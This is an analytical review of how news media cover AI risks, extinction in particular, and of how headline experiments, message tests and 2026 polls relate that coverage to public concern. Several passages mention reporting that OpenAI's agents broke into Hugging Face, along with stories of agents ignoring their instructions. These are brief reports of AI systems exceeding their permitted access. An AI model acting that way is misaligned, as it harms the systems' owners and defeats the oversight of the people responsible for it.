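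### Extinction has no incident count

Human extinction can never appear in a database of past incidents, so if recorded incidents are the standard, any article about it is too much coverage. Critics of such articles often reason roughly this way. In 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

Price (2023) objects in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that frequency is the wrong test for a catastrophe, because the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. There had been no earlier shuttle disasters to count, but engineers had warned that cold weather could cause the seals in the shuttle's rockets to fail, and managers overruled them.

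This argument can also lead to the opposite conclusion about extinction, that it gets too little coverage. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. With a population of eight billion, that is 240 million expected deaths. If newspapers allocated space by expected deaths, extinction would get far more than its current 7.2% of articles on AI harms, and might leave little room for other harms.

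Price's argument is about whether institutions can dismiss a risk, not how many articles it deserves, and few people would want a newspaper edited on that principle. Price also considers the objection that a tiny chance of a big enough disaster could justify almost any precaution, and replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. Those probabilities are disputed. Price also used to direct a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so *Nature*'s editors could reasonably question Price's impartiality. But the principle is sound, so an absence of past incidents can't show that extinction risk gets too much coverage.

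### Why some risks get more coverage

Researchers and critics give several reasons for skewed coverage, and the available counts can test some of them.

If newsrooms mostly cover what institutions give them, their topics should resemble those in press releases. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of this in coverage of language models in health. News articles and research press releases both focused on research and help with clinical decisions, while TikTok and Reddit gave more attention to consumer uses, especially mental health support. But these topics are uses of AI, not risks, and journalists may have chosen clinical subjects independently.

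News coverage and the research literature emphasize different AI risks. Misinformation appeared in 46% of the papers behind the MIT repository, the smallest share of any of the seven risk domains, but in the news it was practically tied with system safety for fourth place. Reporters do not seem to have copied researchers' priorities, and they also get stories from companies, campaigners and politicians.

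**Drama.** Economic risks appeared in about three and a half times as many articles as existential ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reporters preferred dramatic subjects such as extinction and weapons to slow economic change. Drama may better explain how reporters present a subject once they have chosen it. For example, the news site Axios reported on the Delphi study under the headline *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), though the study also covered who was responsible for reducing each risk and which industries were most vulnerable.

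Axios added that the chances of these harms stayed above 10% even with mitigations. In the study, that was true of only three of the five risks in the headline. With mitigations, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition between AI developers fell to 7%, and the chance of harm from false information was also no longer above 10%. Environmental harm stayed above 10%, as did inequality and unemployment, but these were not in the headline. This single article is an example of coverage favoring catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show how common such coverage is.

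**Local politics.** Of the explanations, local politics has the best evidence, which comes from differences between left-wing and right-wing outlets in the United States. These outlets could cover the same products, lawsuits and elections, but they emphasised different harms in ways that suited their politics. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence because laws, events and the mix of outlets also vary.

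Reporters may prefer harms that are easy to illustrate, with a victim, a date and a photograph. This fits the low coverage of overreliance and the environment, and Zhou and colleagues' finding that most items about AI in health concerned isolated cases. Job losses are a slow, statistical harm, but a newspaper can interview an illustrator who has lost her clients, so this preference could explain either high or low coverage of them. That makes the explanation less useful until someone tests it, for example by comparing coverage of similar harms with and without a named victim.

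Much of the interest in economic harm may exist simply because most readers have a job or depend on somebody who does, and because the business publications in the sample write about work and money every day.

### Subjects that the categories hide

The two counts by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024, so they don't include the reporting on OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face or on Jacob Coxon's resignation. Repeating the counts with newer articles would help, but several subjects people now argue about would not be visible under the old categories.

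The seven-domain scheme groups some very different risks together. One domain includes both energy use by data centres and unemployment, another includes agents that ignore their instructions and chatbots that get a date wrong, and a third includes attacks on hospital computers and fake celebrity endorsements. Some risks also fit more than one category. The Hugging Face break-in could reasonably count as a cyberattack, a safety failure or a security problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap between weapons and dangerous capabilities, since an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs to both.

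Coverage of chatbots and mental health is even harder to track. The six-country study would probably put emotional dependence on a chatbot under overreliance, which appeared in 9.3% of all articles on harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* has a broader "cognitive" category, which appeared in 14.2% and includes damage to mental health and the loss of human creativity. But it classified the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom a chatbot had encouraged to kill Queen Elizabeth II, under content safety. The cognitive category therefore leaves out one of the best-known stories about a chatbot's influence on a troubled user.

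Zhou and colleagues' data run two months longer, to December 2024. In these data, posts on TikTok and Reddit, where mental health was most prominent, were less likely than news articles or press releases to mention any risks. Someone who learned about chatbot therapy from social media in those years would probably have heard more about its benefits than its dangers. Coverage of people harmed by chatbots may have changed this considerably since then.

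A useful count of AI coverage in 2025 and 2026 would record specific subjects, such as data centres or autonomous agents, before grouping them into broader domains. It should also report each month separately, because a single incident or resignation can dominate the news for a week but barely change the annual total.

### Panic or hype?

Critics accuse AI coverage of two opposite faults. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that the media have amplified extinction warnings from a small, well-funded movement. Others, including Brennen and colleagues in Britain and Dandurand and colleagues in Canada, say that coverage follows the industry's agenda and is too optimistic about its products.

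Weiss-Blatt's evidence is mainly about who issues the warnings, who funds them and which alarming stories result. It can show that a campaign exists and has reached the press, but not how much of the coverage the campaign accounts for.

In the 27-country study, GPT-4o found some kind of harm in 38% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers had downloaded, and an existential risk in slightly under 3%. Even if it missed three in ten of the articles that mentioned existential risk, the true share would be only about 4%, so extinction is unlikely to have dominated AI coverage in those years.

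There may still have been a short panic that the average doesn't show. The study covers 34 months, and the letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both appeared in spring 2023. The search terms also included "driverless car" and "virtual reality", which brought in many articles to which extinction wasn't relevant. Counting articles gives a front-page warning the same weight as a passing remark in the business section, although the warning probably reaches many more people.

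There is also only limited evidence that coverage is too optimistic. The older studies that Brause and co-authors reviewed found mostly positive coverage, but positive claims can be accurate. Many of the 62% of articles in which GPT-4o found no harm may have been neutral rather than promotional. In Zhou and colleagues' more recent data on health, news articles were roughly neutral on average and were the most negative of the five types of content, while press releases were positive. Journalists in this area were more reserved than the institutions that supplied their material, although health coverage is only a small part of AI news.

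Coverage could be mostly favourable to AI and still exaggerate the risk of extinction in the few articles that discuss it, so evidence of one fault doesn't rule out the other. Some critics see both faults in the same article. *Nature*'s editorial said that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. On that view, a story in which the head of an AI lab warns of extinction both exaggerates the risk and promotes the industry.

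Researchers can't settle whether that is true by counting topics alone. They would also have to record who made each claim about extinction, whether that person had a financial interest, and whether the article included anyone who disagreed. The critics of industry would have a good case if most of the claims came from AI companies and went unchallenged, while Weiss-Blatt's case would be stronger if most came from campaign groups and the researchers they fund.

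## Experiments on how risk stories change readers' views

Existential risk appears in about 7% of articles on AI harms, but that figure doesn't measure how those articles affect readers. To measure the effect, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Nearly all of these experiments are about AI itself.

### Three experiments with extinction headlines

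Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of an AI catastrophe makes people care less about the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, but that does not make them representative of either country.

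Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, another's covered present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third's described benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

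Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might confuse a harm's likelihood with its severity, so in the second experiment participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, participants answered all three questions.

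In the third experiment, participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if one of them is a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps people who did not believe in the catastrophe also gave it a low score for impact, in which case the new questions had not fully separated impact from likelihood.

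The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
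| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this.

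The existential headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range, and by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, or about 3%.

### Does one worry push out another?

Ratings of immediate harm rose in six of the seven comparisons that involved them, though they should have fallen if fear of extinction displaced other worries. Only one of these rises is statistically significant after adjustment. It came from the first experiment, in which people who had read only about existential threats also considered AI more capable of causing present harms.

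The exception is the second experiment, in which existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harm by 0.42 points. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but this does not prove there was no effect. The third experiment gives a better reason to doubt the result. Its published estimate and unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

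The increases are harder to interpret because the control group read nothing. The other groups had read about existential risk, but they had also just been thinking about AI in the news, which could account for some of their extra concern about present harms. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings since the letters of spring 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen some already.

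In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. That is a fair reading of the results, which count against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI and so worries less about discrimination or job losses when they worry more about extinction.

### Limited attention in newsrooms and parliaments

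Most critics who call extinction risk a distraction are worried about institutions as well as individual readers, because newspapers have a limited number of AI reporters, foundations have limited budgets, and legislatures can hold only so many hearings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it considered fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

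Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the critics' reasoning step by step. On their account, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
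- Political leaders write laws for future AI instead of the systems people already use.

The argument is that these four effects, if they occur, leave present harms with less attention than they should get. None of the effects depends on what ordinary readers worry about. A parliament could hold six hearings on runaway AI and none on faulty welfare software even if no voter's opinions changed. The headline experiments therefore don't test this version of the argument.

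Swoboda and colleagues doubt it for other reasons. Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 level, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increased talk of risk. They add that more investment might also pay for work on present problems. They also point out that academics and many others, not only executives, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The point about signatories is weaker, because the list does not show whom reporters call afterwards, and German newspapers quoted Musk and Altman more often than anyone else about language models. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

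Critics of warnings about AI risk do not all have the same interests. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, described the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg similarly argued for focusing on current problems when he was president of global affairs at Meta, a major AI developer.

Government actions in late 2023, after the first wave of extinction warnings, give both sides a little support. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's summit at Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four discussions about risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth with harm to society. The organisers explained that other national and international bodies were already handling the more immediate problems.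 Neither event shows what officials would have done without the warnings.

An experiment on institutions would be difficult, but it could follow the model of King and colleagues' work with 48 American outlets. A group of newsrooms could agree to publish stories on extinction in randomly chosen weeks. Researchers would then count the newsrooms' stories on other AI harms in those weeks and record which AI harms legislators mentioned. Critics would have their first good evidence of displacement in newsrooms if the extinction stories replaced stories about biased algorithms, but their argument would be much weaker if the extinction stories mostly replaced stories about celebrities.

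### Which messages people find compelling

A headline can make a risk seem more real without making anyone want to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would move people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they say they want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI.

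A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, using quotas and weights to match the population on age, education, 2024 presidential vote and other characteristics. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw every message three or four times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score.

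Of the six topics, jobs ranked first and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The test supports talking about jobs instead of extinction, but Trippenbach and colleagues write that it also validates their case for talking about relationships and mental health. Relationships were not one of the six themes tested. The evidence for them comes from an earlier poll in five countries, in which 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Mental health did poorly in the test, which the researchers attribute to one message about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as most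 compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling.

That explanation is reasonable, but it applies to the other themes too. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can lower its score, and better writing might have raised the score for extinction. The paper also attributes the low score to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their difficulty relating to unfamiliar dangers, none of which the test measured.

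The ranking is relative, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages alarmed people. It also measures what respondents found compelling, not what they did afterwards, and the two may differ. In the team's own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People can believe in a danger without giving it priority, so the ranking does not conflict with the finding that extinction headlines increase concern about catastrophe. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% considered it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

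The researchers consider extinction a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want it at the bottom of the list. But the result also suits their organisations' strategy, which is to build public pressure through everyday concerns, then use it to win rules that would reduce catastrophic risks as well. This strategy is almost the reverse of the distraction argument, because it assumes that attention to present harms can help with future ones.

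### One victim or one incident

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports on a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than those about statistics. Readers also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and this difference statistically accounted for the extra concern. A news story about one victim may therefore alarm readers more than one that reports a larger number of cases, regardless of which gives a better idea of the danger. This may also partly explain why extinction is a difficult subject to communicate, since it has no victims yet.

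Describing a real incident may make catastrophic risk more convincing, as describing a victim does for present harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants reacted to a script on AI risk. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The firm reports that participants then stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering, and that many were horrified.

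This is suggestive, but it was not a controlled experiment. Different people heard the two scripts, and the firm also changed other passages. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The summary doesn't include the number of participants or any scores. In the first round, participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the added fear may not have been necessary to win their support.

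### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Counts of who gets quoted would matter most for risk perception if readers reacted differently to the same claim from different people. A researcher could test whether they do by writing an article claiming that a new model might help somebody build a biological weapon, and crediting the claim to a lab's chief executive in one version, a professor in another and a campaigner in a third. Some readers might find the claim more believable from the executive because it seems to hurt the company, while others might take it as a boast about how powerful the product is.

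No published experiment seems to have compared these three for AI. The closest one with results is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could save energy, and two described how much it uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet reporting on scientists' findings. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5.

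| Message | Credited to a scientist | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The choice of message made a difference of about 50 points, compared with two at most for the choice of messenger. The messenger affected only one of the many other outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and a single result like that could easily be chance.

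The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. Here too, raising one worry seems to have increased others instead of displacing them, though the first worry in this case was about the environment, not extinction.

This result is not enough to conclude that sources don't matter, because a scientist and a reporter describing scientists' work are very similar messengers, and neither is selling AI or campaigning against it. Brodeur and colleagues cite one experiment with a wider range of messengers, in which Hafner and co-authors (2019) tried to influence how households chose their heating. The four messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, but again the content had a substantial effect and the messenger did not.

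Findings about global heating may not carry over to AI, because people already hold different opinions of the experts in each field. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology was also a weaker predictor of views of AI science than of views of climate science or science in general. Citing a professor may therefore add less credibility to a story about AI than to one about the climate, but it may also divide readers less along party lines.

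Surveys of trust suggest that sources should matter to readers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans' trusted sources of guidance on AI safety include university researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. But people who name a preferred expert in a survey may pay little attention to who is speaking when they read an article, much as the Flemish journalists trusted polls but gave more weight to tweets.

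The dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) comes from an experiment with a suitable range of sources. In April 2026, Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults a mock post from the social network Weibo about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or science influencers. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds, then answered questions about its credibility and their fear of AI. Zhang has published the data and the design, but apparently not yet the findings. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two sources. It also didn't include campaigners as a source, and Chinese readers' reactions to a government warning may be a poor guide to how readers elsewhere would react.

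Agreement among experts may be more persuasive than the opinion of any one of them. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. The experiments tested only favourable messages, but consensus might also make warnings more persuasive, which would help explain why the organisers of open letters collect so many signatures.

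One existing survey provides some of the material for a better test. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans real statements about AI without the speakers' names. Of the voters in the survey, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, 38% with Altman that AI will speed up scientific progress, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. These figures don't measure the speakers' influence because the statements differ. The researchers could have measured it by showing a randomly chosen half of the sample the same statements with the names attached, then comparing agreement between the halves.

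### From the survey to the news feed

In all these experiments, people read what the researchers gave them and usually answered questions minutes later. The effect may have faded by the next morning. The experiments may also underestimate the effect of news coverage, because readers may see similar warnings every week for years, and that repetition might change opinions more than five headlines can. Only a follow-up survey could show which problem is bigger.

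Participants also rarely saw competing stories. Nobody in the environmental experiment read both positive and negative texts, although a regular newspaper reader probably would. The positive texts raised ratings by about 20 points and the negative ones lowered them by about 29, so somebody who read both would end up only about nine points below the control group if the effects simply added up.

The extinction headlines were also extra reading for people who would otherwise have seen nothing, whereas on a real front page they would take space from other stories. A reader might then care less about biased hiring software because she never saw the article about it. To test for this, researchers could build a mock news site with ten stories, replace one about a present harm with one about extinction for half the visitors, and record what people click on. They could then survey both groups a week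 later to see whether their worries differed.

Whether people choose to hear a warning matters, because those who seek out warnings differ from those whom researchers pay to read them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard, where the median estimate of the risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. That change was far larger than the one the headlines produced, but a talk is much longer than five headlines, and everyone surveyed had chosen to attend. The survey had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker. Attendees who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least, so regular readers of AI news might react less to another warning than people who normally skip such stories.

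People can't react to risk stories they haven't seen, and most participants in the August 2026 focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in until the researchers told them about it.

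## Whether public concern follows the news

Outside experiments, people choose their own news and forget much of it. Surveys can show whether their concern still changes in response to coverage, and nearly all the surveys below are about AI. But nobody assigns the public its news at random, so surveys are better at showing that concern has risen than at explaining why.

### How worried people are

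In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Roser compared five surveys of randomly selected American adults and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The table shows three of these surveys, which also appear in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The other poll in the table comes from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

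| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question about AI | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will it do more harm or good in daily life? | 55% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does its growing use make you more concerned or excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Reuters | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Is its impact on society negative or positive? | 39% | 11% |
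| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is it bad or good for society? | 57% | 42% |

The polling company Ipsos ran the last two polls three weeks apart, and both asked about society. Half the people in the September poll were unsure or gave no answer, while 99% of those in the October poll took a side, so the 18-point rise in negative answers does not show that negative opinion grew by that much.

Trends are more reliable when the question stays the same. In Pew's 2021 survey, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Pew had changed its wording slightly in between, from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence", but that can hardly explain so large a shift.

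*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. In Britain, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

The wording matters even more for extinction. Jain's poll in May and June found that 27% of voters considered it likely, and 33% of the adults in the October poll saw a "high risk" of it. Quinnipiac University's second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. They may, but someone could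 also choose "somewhat concerned" because they think the outcome would be horrible, even if the chance is tiny.

In Jain's poll, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than voters in general to put AI among their two top issues. About 27% of all voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 6% of all voters.

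### What people name without a list

Reading out a list of risks puts them in respondents' minds. To find out which AI issues people already had in mind, Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022), in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, put an open question to 14,988 German adults in 15 surveys between May 2020 and April 2021. They asked which AI issues had recently been "of most concern to you personally". Respondents could type up to three answers or reply that no issue had concerned them. The question was one of many on changing subjects, so interest in AI was not people's reason for taking part.

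Just over half of respondents had not been concerned with AI at all, and 41.5% named at least one issue. Two thirds of those who named something mentioned an application, most often self-driving cars. Only 943 people mentioned an ethical issue, which is 15.2% of those who named anything and 6.3% of the whole sample. Among them, the most common subject was whether people can control AI, followed by surveillance. Hardly anyone mentioned fairness, accountability or transparency.

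"Concern" here is closer to having something on one's mind than to fear, since people also named medicine and smart homes. The researchers counted job losses separately from ethical issues, so more than 6.3% had some possible harm in mind.

People rank the ethical challenges of AI differently when they are given a list. In an earlier German survey by Kieslich and other colleagues, which used a fixed list, people rated unclear accountability and loss of control as major challenges. When Germans had to supply their own answers, control still came first but accountability almost disappeared. It seems that they took accountability seriously when somebody mentioned it but rarely thought of it themselves.

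The public paid little attention to ethics, which broadly matches press coverage. Kieslich and colleagues reviewed studies of AI coverage and concluded that ethics was a niche topic in Germany as elsewhere. One study of German newspapers found more than twice as many articles about AI's opportunities as about its risks. But when German articles did discuss risks, they often featured accountability and transparency, which the public barely mentioned. The press figures come from earlier studies, not from a count of articles in the months of the surveys, and both the studies and the surveys predate ChatGPT.

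### Concern and coverage side by side

The October poll asked Americans how much risk they saw in each of five possible consequences of AI. The table shows their answers next to the closest categories from two counts of news coverage by Allaham and colleagues. The coverage figures are for the United States, except the one for extinction, which covers 27 countries.

| Risk | Adults who see a high risk, October 2026 | Nearest category of coverage, 2022–2024 | Share of articles on AI harms |
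|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | Misuse | 31.1% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9.2% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4% |
| Human extinction | 33% | Existential risk | 7.2% |

Only the rankings can be compared, because the percentages measure different things. Hacking and job losses are near the top for both the public and the press, and extinction is at the bottom for both. The clear exception is dependence on AI, which worries almost as many people as job losses, although the press seldom covers it. Perhaps people notice this risk in themselves or their children without reading about it. Or perhaps the poll drew their attention to it, as the German list did with accountability.

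Privacy may be another exception. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 83% were concerned about its effect on personal privacy, nearly as many as were concerned about misinformation (84%). But privacy and security appeared in 14.4% of American articles on AI harms, a smaller share than any other domain except overreliance.

The match is weak evidence that public concern follows the news. The coverage is at least two years older than the poll, "misuse" includes much more than hacking, and with only five risks, a similar order could easily be a coincidence.

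### What could produce a match

Even a close match between news coverage and public concern would have the same three possible explanations as the one in Chapel Hill. Stories about job losses may worry readers, editors may run those stories because readers are already worried, or layoffs may both alarm workers and give reporters something to write about.

The German data show how hard it is to choose between the first two. The best predictor of whether someone named an AI issue was interest in AI, which the researchers measured on a five-point scale. Each extra point multiplied the odds by 3.8, which would raise a 45% chance of naming an issue to about 76%. But two of the four statements used to measure interest were about following articles on AI with attention or interest. People may therefore have more AI issues in mind because they read more about AI, or they may read more because they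 already care about the subject.

The third explanation fits some risks better than others. A translator can lose clients without reading about AI, but the break-in at Hugging Face could affect public opinion only if somebody reported it. Even then, the public's reaction may be poor evidence of how much influence newsrooms have, because most of them would have covered a break-in on that scale whatever their usual sources or habits.

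### Did concern rise in September 2026?

A sudden burst of news helps test whether public concern follows the news, because slower influences, such as people's experience with chatbots, change little in a few weeks. One such burst came in September 2026, when Coxon resigned, researchers issued new warnings and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. In the poll of 17–20 September, 69% of respondents had followed the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight.

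Yet the two polls that repeated an earlier question found little change. In one, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so the margin for the difference is about four and the rise could be chance. If the rise was real and came entirely from people who had followed the news, about 4% of them changed their minds on balance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, two points lower than in March.

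Both questions may have been poorly suited to this test because they were about AI's effects on society now or on daily life in the future, while the biggest stories were about a possible catastrophe. A reader could become much more afraid of extinction and still give the same answer about her daily life.

Quinnipiac University asked about the new dangers in September, when stories of rogue agents were recent. 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. This counts somewhat against the idea that the public simply adopts the news agenda, but without a figure from before the summer, it is impossible to tell whether the share more concerned about agents had been much lower.

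The polling company YouGov reported a clearer rise. It published its poll of 18–21 September as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology in Britain. YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take polls. Roser excluded this method because it can give badly biased results, but the bias matters less for a trend if the method stays the same.

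YouGov's older figures suggest that fear of extinction was already changing before September. In 2023, shortly after the letter calling for a pause, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. According to MarketingProfs, the figure was 36% in a survey at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then reported that it had risen again since March of that year. The fall after 2023 is consistent with concern rising after alarming news and then fading. But the 2023 question came last of three, and the first two may have affected the answers.

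AI did not become the public's main political concern either. *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (YouGov, 2026) reports that inflation ranked first in a poll from early October. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities at the end of that month. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) also describes a survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Concern about AI could still have risen substantially, because the share of people who put it in their top two issues could have doubled from 6% and remained far behind inflation.

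General opinion of AI seems to have become at most slightly more negative. Worry about catastrophe probably grew, but nobody has measured well by how much. It is also unclear how long any rise lasted, because the last of these AI polls ended on 13 October and did not repeat a question from before September.

### Other influences on concern

By February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI, though only 23% did so regularly, according to YouGov (2026). Quinnipiac reported in March that use was increasing while opinion worsened, so familiarity has not reassured the country as a whole. In October, 50% considered AI good for them personally and 42% good for society. Something other than personal experience must explain the difference. News is an obvious candidate, but so are conversations with friends and sympathy for people with less secure jobs.

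Knowing more about AI does not seem to calm people either. In the survey from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, 13 points more than among the general public. They may understand the danger better, or may just have read more warnings.

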